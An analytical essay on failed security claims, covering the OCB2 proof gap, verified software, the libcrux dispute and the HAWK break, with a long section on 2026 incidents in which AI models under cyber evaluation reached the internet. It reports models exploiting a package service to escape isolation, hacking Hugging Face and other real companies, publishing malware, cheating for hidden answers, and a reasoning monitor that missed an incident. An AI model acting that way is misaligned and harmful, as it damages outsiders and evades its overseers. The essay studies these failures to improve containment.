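The security proof for OCB2 was wrong. OCB2 is a method of *authenticated encryption*, which keeps a message secret and lets the recipient detect any change to it. Phillip Rogaway published it with the proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reports that cryptographers widely believed the method secure because of its proofs. The paper shows how an attacker who obtains the encryption of a single, almost entirely known message can forge another that the recipient will accept.

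OCB2 divides a message into blocks and encrypts each with a cipher E and a key K. It also uses a secret mask Δ, which depends on the block's position in the message. It applies the mask to a block M in one of two ways:

XE: C = E_K(M ⊕ Δ)

XEX: C = E_K(M ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ

XEX is secure even against an attacker who can have blocks decrypted as well as encrypted. XE saves one operation but is secure only for encryption. A theorem allowed a scheme to mix the two, as long as it never used both with the same mask.

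OCB2 used XE for the last block of a message and XEX for the blocks before it, so the choice for a given block depended on the message's length. The fifth block had the same mask in a five-block message as in an eight-block message, but OCB2 processed it with XE in the first case and XEX in the second. An attacker could therefore violate the condition by sending the recipient a message of a different length. The theorem about mixing XE and XEX was correct, but the 2004 proof applied it to a scheme that did not meet its condition.

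This mistake survived for 14 years. Inoue and Minematsu found it while rereading the proofs for educational purposes and looking for possible improvements. They believed the design was secure, so they first tried to repair the gap, and they turned it into an attack only after several attempts had failed. Their report said the attacks did not affect the secrecy of messages. Less than three weeks later, other researchers showed how to recover entire messages. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee responsible for the standard, announced a "major weakness" in January 2019, and ISO/IEC (2020) removed OCB2 from the next edition.

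OCB2's design was almost right. A version that uses XEX where OCB2 wrongly used XE has a valid proof and needs only one extra ⊕ operation per message, but it cannot exchange messages with the original.

Computer checking would probably have caught the error in the OCB2 proof, because a proof checker rejects any use of a theorem whose conditions have not been shown to hold. It would not have helped with WPA2, where every step of the proof was valid.

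OCB2's successor, OCB3, does not mix XE and XEX in this way, and the 2018 attacks do not work on it, but its proof had a smaller gap. Like most such methods, OCB3 needs a *nonce*, a number that must be different for every message, such as the packet number in Wi-Fi. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* reports that the proof relied on an unstated condition about the nonce's length. With short nonces, users can lose both secrecy and authenticity until they change the key, even if they implement OCB3 correctly and never repeat a nonce.

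### Testing verified systems

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and carry on if some of them fail. Each of the three systems had a machine-checked proof that it kept the data consistent. Fonseca's team read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs.

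Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the users' programs. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the system sent messages by a method that allows duplicates. One of the faulty tools could report success after the proof checker had crashed.

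The team found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. Programmers find protocols the hardest part, because the computers must agree on the order of events while messages go missing and machines fail. Unverified systems of the same kind have had protocol bugs, so the proofs had prevented the errors they covered. Testers could also use the proofs to decide where to look, since the bugs were concentrated where verified code met unverified code. The team built a testing tool for those places that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

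Fonseca's team studied a small sample of three research systems and did not run the same tests on unverified rivals. Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah made that comparison for compilers. In 2011 they published results from Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes crashed or silently produced a wrong program.

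One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code prescribes. Csmith found errors in CompCert too, but in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the stage that first reads the source code. By early 2011 the team had used about six years of processor time testing the version then under development without finding a wrong translation. All the other compilers had errors in their middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but the team found none in CompCert's.

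CompCert's simplicity may explain part of the difference, since it attempts fewer optimizations than its best-known competitors and so has fewer places to go wrong. But the testers had no stake in the proof and used the same method on every compiler, so their results are strong evidence that verification removes real bugs.

### seL4 and the timing of correct hardware

The proofs about the seL4 kernel cover more of the steps from design to machine code. They show that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification. For some processors, they also show that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users of those versions need not trust the compiler. Further proofs show that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from changing or reading data without permission. All these proofs depend on the assumptions about hardware, assembly code and start-up code described earlier, and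 the proof about reading data does not cover information leaked through timing.

As Spectre showed, hardware that works exactly as specified can still leak information through timing. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) tested several generations of the two main processor families for such leaks. In each test, two programs took turns on one processor, and one tried to signal to the other through components that keep traces of recent activity, such as caches. Between turns, the researchers applied every known countermeasure that did not depend on undocumented details of the chip. Each processor still had at least one significant channel.

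*No Security Without Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and Heiser, 2018) reported a second set of tests, which again found a remaining channel on each of four processors. On the three Intel chips, the only documented way to clear the caches inside a processor core was to clear the entire cache system, which took up to 12 milliseconds on the oldest. At that rate, a computer that switched programs 100 times a second and cleared the caches each time would have no time for anything else. An update Intel issued after Spectre closed the remaining channels on its newer chips, but only when combined with this slow clearing.

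Like Kocher and colleagues, they want manufacturers to specify more in the instruction set, which describes what software can rely on. Their version would let the operating system divide up or reset every shared component. Gernot Heiser, one of the three, is also one of seL4's developers, so his group has measured a leak that its own proof does not cover.

### libcrux and hpke-rs

In 2026 a dispute began over libcrux, an encryption library that its makers had described much less carefully than this. Two years earlier, in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024) had announced an implementation of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers, that was formally verified to be correct. Their company, Cryspen, included it in libcrux. The work also helped uncover a timing bug in other implementations that could have revealed private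 keys.

Symbolic Software (2026), a security company, quotes marketing claims that the libcrux library "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". The company's founder, Kobeissi, examined libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. By June 2026, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) listed 13 vulnerabilities, 11 of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications or proofs.

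The nine include the flaws with the clearest consequences for users. On some computers, libcrux put bytes in the wrong order, which caused decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that keeps renewing its keys. Another library, hpke-rs, numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter to give each one a different nonce. After 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces repeated, with consequences like those in Wi-Fi. The same kind of mistake had broken Bentley's binary search and the Therac-25's turntable check.

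A program that sent 1,000 messages a second under one key would reach the counter's limit in about 50 days, but most programs would never reach it. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in Rust software, rates the bug critical, at 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026) groups several hpke-rs flaws, including an integer overflow, but rates them moderate. The OSV entry also credits Kobeissi with first reporting another flaw, a missing check on the keys that two parties exchange. RustSec's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026) notes that the standard hpke-rs implements requires this check.

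### Bhargavan's reply

Cryspen responded on 12 February, a week after Kobeissi's first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that using formal verification does not make a library free of bugs. Over a decade, he had repeatedly seen bugs in the unverified code around large verified components, but none in the components themselves.

His main evidence was HACL*, an older library that he had helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. A compiler turns its 245,000 lines of verified source code into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C accompany the generated code and make up little more than 1% of the C and assembly that people run. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications they had checked the code against. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, for example in how it handled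 byte order on computers that the developers had not tested.

Littlewood and Strigini wanted this sort of count of failed proofs. However, it covers only one library and comes from one of its authors, who gives no number for the bugs in the unverified part. The results from Fonseca's team and Kobeissi's own nine-to-four split support the general pattern.

Bhargavan also listed what users of libcrux still had to trust, including the verification tools, the Rust compiler and all the unverified modules. He noted that the library was in pre-release and that Cryspen proved nothing about timing leaks in the compiled program. The company had begun revising its documentation that week to state the guarantees more precisely. But Bhargavan mentioned only two of the bugs reported by then and, as Symbolic Software complained, did not mention hpke-rs.

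He also wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and said that he would be very interested to hear of one. Kobeissi's company published three such bugs the same day.

### Four errors inside the boundary

Two of the three were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits, and later scales a shrunken number y back up to the nearest whole number to

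3329 · y / 2ᵈ.

Computers usually divide whole numbers by discarding the remainder. To round to the nearest whole number, a programmer first adds half the divisor. The divisor here is 2ᵈ, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It added 1,664, which is the right amount for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 4, zero should scale back up to zero, but the specification gives 1664/16, or 104. One such disagreement with the standard is enough to make the specification wrong, though Symbolic Software exaggerates in saying that the two disagree on every input. With d = 11, they agree on zero and on one.

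The other specification error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM converts some lists of numbers to a form that it can multiply faster, and has to convert them back before adding them to ordinary lists. In one formula, the specification added the two forms directly, rather like adding miles to kilometres.

In both cases the program that people ran was correct, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error. Neither side drew this conclusion. Symbolic Software argues that a completed proof would have shown the program correct against the wrong definition, but no sound checker can accept a proof that a program and a specification agree when they compute different things. The two mistakes could remain in the specification from August 2024 only because the checker had never compared it with the program.

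Symbolic Software traced this to the build settings, which made the checker accept the relevant modules without proof, although Cryspen's list of verified code marked them as complete. This also concealed the third error, a false statement in a proof. The proof was for a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, but it relied on a statement that each number fits in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the statement from a similar function for one-bit numbers. The checker skipped slow modules like this one by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic test in the repository that turned on the full check.

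Bhargavan had written that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code has passed verification. If Symbolic Software has read the settings correctly, which others can check because they are public, that cannot be true for the slow modules.

The fourth error became known a few days later, in the code for ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. According to Symbolic Software, a specification of multiplication was wrong, which made the proofs for a fast version of the code unsound. The developers had included the faulty specification as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so the checker could also accept false conclusions that followed from it.

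Bhargavan's sentence about verified code was thus out of date within hours, and should not be taken as an answer to the later versions of Kobeissi's paper. Neither Bhargavan nor his company, Cryspen, seems to have publicly disputed the four errors. The three in ML-KEM did not make the running program compute anything wrong, but they showed that Cryspen had listed some code as verified when its checker had not checked it.

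Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen's business depended on the reputation of verified software. Symbolic Software offers security services, ends its posts with an invitation to hire it, and later released a competitor to hpke-rs. Relations were also bad. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them four days later. This is a reason to be careful with each side's description of the other's motives, but it doesn't affect whether 1,664 is the right number.

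Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) reports that the company split off its cryptographic engineering in June as CE Labs. The current version of Kobeissi's paper therefore uses that name. Cryspen itself is now called pereq.

### Three faults of proofs

These cases contain three different faults, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

A proof can be true but establish too little, as the proof for WPA2 did. The same goes for the HACL* proofs that relied on two mistaken specifications, since the code did match them. No proof checker can detect this fault, because a checker compares the program with the specification, not the specification with what users need. People have to read the specification, and they can also test the program against answers from an independent source. Cryspen does this with standard sets of test cases, although a test helps only on the kinds of computer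 where someone runs it.

A proof can also be wrong, as the OCB2 proof and the libcrux proof about 12-bit numbers were. A sound checker prevents this if it runs on the entire proof and the axioms are true. In libcrux, the checker did not run on the entire proof for ML-KEM, and at least one axiom for ML-DSA was false.

Finally, a proof can be true of code other than the code that runs. This happened in Wasmtime, whose developers changed a verified part of the compiler without updating the model behind the proof. It can also happen when nobody changes anything. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into another language, F*, and the proofs are about the translation. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five examples in which the Rust code passes its tests and hax translates it without a warning, but the proof misses a security flaw. In some of them, the translation behaves differently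 from the original. Kobeissi wrote the examples to deceive the tool, so they don't show that libcrux contains such flaws, but they matter to anyone who accepts code from strangers because it comes with a proof.

A compiler can introduce the same fault at the next stage. Programmers often write encryption code so that its steps do not depend on secret data, which prevents some timing leaks. Bhargavan acknowledges that compilers sometimes undo this precaution, and a proof about the source code would not reveal the change.

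The direct remedy is to prove properties of the machine code itself. This used to take too much work for most software, but AI systems have greatly reduced the work needed. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google to prove central security properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal's reference software, including the secrecy of its initial key exchange. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a checker has verified. People still have to trust some 26,000 lines that describe the processor and specify what the software should do, and a wrong constant could be hard to find in that many lines.

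Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental encryption library released in late November, takes the same approach further. AI models wrote the whole library in assembly language for six processor families, along with proofs that each algorithm matches its specification and runs in constant time. The timing proofs apply to the developers' own model of each instruction set. Ge and colleagues found that an instruction set does not describe everything that affects how long a real processor takes.

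## The isolated AI test environments of 2026

AI models that can write proofs about encryption software can also break into computers, and companies measure this ability before they release a new model. They run the tests in sandboxes that, like air-gapped networks, are supposed to have no connection to the internet. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models under test had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organizations.

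### Testing without safeguards

Publicly available models come with safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that block activities such as writing malware. If a model failed a hacking test with its classifiers on, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the skill or the classifiers had stopped it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, turns the classifiers off during testing to measure the most a model can do and to decide what safeguards the released version needs. Anthropic tests its Claude models in a similar way.

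Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

With the classifiers off, only the isolation and whatever restraint the model learned in training protect outsiders. The formula from Ord and colleagues shows how much then depends on the isolation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an environment has an overlooked way out, and a company runs 1,000 tests in it. If a model with full safeguards would use the way out to attack somebody in one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one attack is about 10% if the way out exists, and about 0.1% after accounting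 for the 1% chance that it does.

OpenAI found that the software and instructions its customers get can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tests. If removing them raises the rate to one run in 100, an attack is almost certain whenever there is a way out. The overall risk is then the 1% chance that the isolation is flawed. Apart from OpenAI's factor of 100, these numbers are illustrative, but they fit the conclusion of Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

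### OpenAI's package service

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The announcement described the test environment as "highly isolated", but stated an exception in the same sentence. Models could install software packages through a program on OpenAI's own network that fetched the packages from outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this program and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to look for them.

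A week later OpenAI added that the environment had not given the models "direct" internet access. This was true, but the package service had direct access, so it belonged to the trusted computing base. The isolation held only if the service fetched packages and did nothing else, no matter what a model sent it. That was a risky assumption in a test of how well models find flaws in software. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the incident that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

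The report also shows that the isolation had failed weeks earlier. On 8 May an agent (a model that works through a task on its own) received an exercise it could not finish without the internet. It tried and failed to get out through the package service. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. Around that time an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand what this meant for containment.

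On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test that was misusing the package service, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

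Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it had found but kept the path through the service, much as AECL had changed the Therac-25's switches but kept relying on its software.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face attributed it to an autonomous AI system running on an unknown model. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not compare evidence and link the intrusion to OpenAI's own tests until 20 July, after another internal alert.

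Some of the protection worked. When one agent tried to reach the internet without going through the package service, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The company also reports no effect on customer data or products. But the agents got further into OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of its research computers.

### Anthropic's open connection

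OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. In six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The earliest incident happened in April.

All six runs took place in or interacted with environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

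In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows from the company's database. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used information from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

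By 30 July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

The false claim of isolation also affected how the models reasoned. Because the prompt had said there was no internet access, a model could mistake any real system it found for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 recognized early that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

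### Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute

In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also broken into another company during a test (Fortune, 2026). According to Shepparton News, Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

The problem also affected OpenAI. In a notice separate from its Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models attacked a real website during an Irregular test because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target.

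In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) dated the intrusions to May and attributed them to an apparently misconfigured test by Irregular.

Four competing companies had therefore relied on the same supplier for isolation, and it failed for all of them. An outside tester can bring in fresh expertise, but because the companies shared one, the industry did not have four independent checks.

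A test that AISI began on 25 July differs from these cases, although reports often group them together, because nobody had claimed that its agents were isolated. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. In 19 cases, agents went beyond what AISI had intended. The most serious involved an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which a human maintainer rejected. ChannelWise reports AISI's view that no model had escaped.

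### A flaw in the path and no isolation at all

OpenAI's test environment had a barrier with one permitted path through it, and the models found flaws in that path. The environment Anthropic used had no barrier to the internet. Trying to open an outside web page from the model's machine before each test would have exposed this, because the page would have loaded. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

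OpenAI's environment would have passed the same check, because its controls did block direct connections. Testers would have found the weakness only by attacking the package service with about as much skill and patience as the models did. Even then, failing to find it would have proved little, as the three unsuccessful attempts after the rebuild show. OpenAI could instead have removed the service, which would have made installing software harder, or at least listed it as an assumption behind the claim of isolation.

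The incidents also differed in how much skill the models showed. OpenAI's models found new flaws in widely used software, while Anthropic's used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A much less capable model might therefore have done the same damage from Anthropic's environment.

### Months without detection

It took weeks or months for anyone to understand that the isolation had failed.

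| Tests | First known failure | Recognized | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | 26 May | 20 July | 8 weeks | An alert, then evidence from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting records for outside investigators |

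It is debatable when OpenAI recognized the problem. One team had seen part of it in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The people who saw the alerts did not treat unexpected internet access as a reason to stop, and this mattered more than any lack of alerts.

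Anthropic had no such alerts. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's description of its monitoring supports this criticism. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The six runs were about one in every 23,500 that it later searched. A random 10% sample would have had a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six, even if the reviewers recognized every incident they saw.

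Searching all the records was not reliable either. Anthropic's July search relied on AI agents and missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident in those records, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of training and testing, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Because Anthropic's July search missed an incident, an initial scan like METR's can offer only limited reassurance.

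Three days into AISI's test, its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the problem within about an hour. AISI had an obvious reason to watch the network because it knew its agents were online, whereas a tester who believes there is no connection has less reason to watch. Anthropic admits that a test environment containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Byres had made a similar complaint about factory managers who used an air gap to justify weak security behind it.

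### Were these only operational failures?

In July Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of *alignment*, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. It reasoned that the models had done as they were told and had believed that everything they attacked was simulated. Anthropic withdrew this view in September, saying that it had relied too much on what Claude *said* it believed.

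Its researchers had restarted the models from different points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself continued its attack in most of the reruns, so the restraint reported in July may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized attacking the target.

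Anthropic now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and would risk harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, but in September METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to records and staff.

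The two explanations are compatible. The misunderstanding with Irregular explains why the models could reach the internet, and the faults in the models help explain what they did there. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. The models' motives matter little to the isolation claim, because a sandbox should isolate the code inside it no matter what that code does.

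OpenAI also blames both its infrastructure and its models. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, for instance by copying a hidden answer. The hacking test then gave them a strong reason to cheat. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Many agents already had a correct answer but wrongly believed that they needed more to pass, so much of the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

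Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined part of this account over a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their review is therefore an independent account of how the agents behaved, but not of why the warnings in May and June failed to stop the tests.

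### What the companies changed

Both companies paused some training of advanced models, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and uses its own models to look for weaknesses. If OpenAI staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should now pause the activity. In June, they let the test continue.

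OpenAI says that technical controls now block all direct and indirect internet access in high-risk tests. It makes one exception, for a service that supplies stored web content for particular tasks. The new isolation therefore also depends on a permitted service doing only what OpenAI intends.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin. Testers should also check that each task has a solution, so that models have less reason to look for one elsewhere. Prompts should set limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of asserting that there is no access, because an instruction still applies if the tester is wrong about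 the connection.

Both companies have added monitoring that can interrupt a test, and both checked whether their new systems would have caught the incidents. OpenAI says its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though it developed the system with the benefit of hindsight. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably blocked the behaviour. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that the internet was simulated.

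## What the failures have in common and where they differ

The AI test environments failed in some ways that engineers had seen before and in others that they had not. Eleven cases compare as follows:

| Case | Claim | What engineers had established | Assumption that failed | What remained true | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | An overdose is impossible | A low calculated probability of hardware faults | Remaining software errors do not matter | The hardware figures may have been right | 10 months |
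| Java generics | Accepted programs never confuse types | Soundness of models of parts of the language | The missing features would not change the result | The proofs about the models | 12 years |
| Spectre | Programs sharing memory cannot read each other's data | Type safety for the values programs compute | Discarded work leaves no trace | Language checks could still stop unauthorized changes | Decades |
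| VENOM | A guest cannot reach the host | A separate virtual machine for each customer | The code imitating a floppy drive was correct | A further layer protected some Xen users | 11 years |
| Natanz | Attacks cannot cross an air gap | No direct internet connection | Nobody would carry the code in | Attackers needed an insider | 2 to 3 years |
| WPA2 | The network protects its traffic | Secrecy of the session key | Devices install each key only once | The key stayed secret | 12 years |
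| OCB2 | Messages stay secret and unaltered | A proof with a gap | XE and XEX never share a mask | The theorem the proof misapplied | 14 years |
| libcrux | The library is formally verified | Proofs about some modules | The checker had checked every module listed | The ML-KEM proof errors did not affect the program's output | 18 months |
| HAWK | Recovering a key takes about 2¹⁵⁰ operations | No serious attack on its keys in two years of review | Attackers cannot find a certain symmetry | Recovering a key is still impractical | 2 years |
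| OpenAI's tests | The environment is highly isolated | A block on direct connections | The package service only fetches packages | The block on direct connections | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's tests | The model has no internet access | Nothing | The supplier had closed the connection | Nothing | 3 to 7 months |

The last column mixes two kinds of delay. For the Therac-25, Natanz and the AI tests, it is the time from the first known failure until somebody recognized what had happened. For the others, it is the time from the claim, or from the introduction of the flaw, until somebody exposed the flaw. The claim listed for Natanz is the one usually made about air gaps, not a statement by the plant's owners.

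### Recurring patterns

Often the people making a claim had shown something narrower than what they claimed. AECL's analysts calculated the odds of hardware faults, and its staff then told hospitals that no overdose could happen. The WPA2 proof covered the secrecy of a key but not how devices installed it. *Provably insecure group authentication* (2020) describes a more extreme example, a protocol for confirming who belongs to a group. The theorems about the protocol may well be valid, but they establish security only against attackers who behave honestly. OCB2 is an exception, because its proof was supposed to establish exactly what users needed but was wrong.

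In other cases the layer below did not behave as the argument assumed. Spectre and the heated memory chips both let programs that obeyed every rule of their language read data they had no right to. Encryption software has a similar problem with the ordinary code around its mathematics. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, 2021) found that only 27.2% of the vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries were cryptographic, while 37.2% were memory-safety errors. Java's generics are a counterexample, because the flaw was in the language and the virtual machine below caught it.

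Combining parts that are safe on their own can make a system unsafe. Null, generics and wildcards caused no problem in models that left out one of the three. WPA2 combined a handshake and an encryption method, each with a valid proof, and OCB2 combined two ways of masking a block, each secure in its own setting. VENOM, by contrast, required only a single coding error.

Several attackers came in through a channel the owners had permitted for maintenance. Staff at isolated sites need USB drives for updates, OpenAI's models needed a way to install software, and a WPA2 access point must resend lost messages. Owners cannot easily close such a channel without stopping the work that depends on it. Anthropic's environment is an exception, because nobody had meant to permit its connection. The UK test described in AISI's *Incident Report* is another, since nobody had claimed it was isolated.

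Sometimes a claim described a different system from the one people built. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives an example from Bluetooth, the short-range radio standard. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with coordinates x and y, and both calculate a shared key from the points. Each then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this was secure. In his version the six digits depended on both coordinates, but in real Bluetooth they depended only on x. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could replace each y with zero without changing the digits. Each device then has an even chance of calculating a key of zero, so in one attempt out of four both use a key the attacker knows.

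Wasmtime's outdated model and Xen's supposedly disabled floppy drive belong here too. WPA2 does not, because devices that followed the standard were vulnerable.

Qualifications also got lost when people repeated a claim, as with seL4 and AWS. OpenAI stated the exception for its package service, but this did not help because the company had misjudged how much depended on that service.

### HAWK and the value of a clean record

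People also treat a record without failures as proof. AECL cited 2,700 hours of use, and nobody published an attack on the WPA2 handshake for more than a decade. The clearest recent example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard.

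The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the selection, moved HAWK and eight other schemes to a third round on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026)). NIST did not treat HAWK's record as proof, and its report named a fuller understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge. The report is quoted by a participant in the discussion under NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). HAWK was out of the competition eleven weeks after it advanced.

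HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To recover a secret key, an attacker must find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain extra symmetry of the lattice would make this much easier, because the attacker could then search a lattice of about half the dimension. They said their result did not affect HAWK at the time and left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry for it.

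Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), who work at Anthropic, prove that with it, recovering a key for HAWK of size n reduces to repeatedly finding the shortest vector in a lattice of dimension n/2 + 1. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, that dimension is 257.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, and of breaking HAWK-1024 from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Both remain impractical to attack. For HAWK-256, a weak version that its designers published as a target, the work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program recovers a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a 96-core server. HAWK's team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published. Doubling the parameters would have restored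 security but made HAWK uncompetitive.

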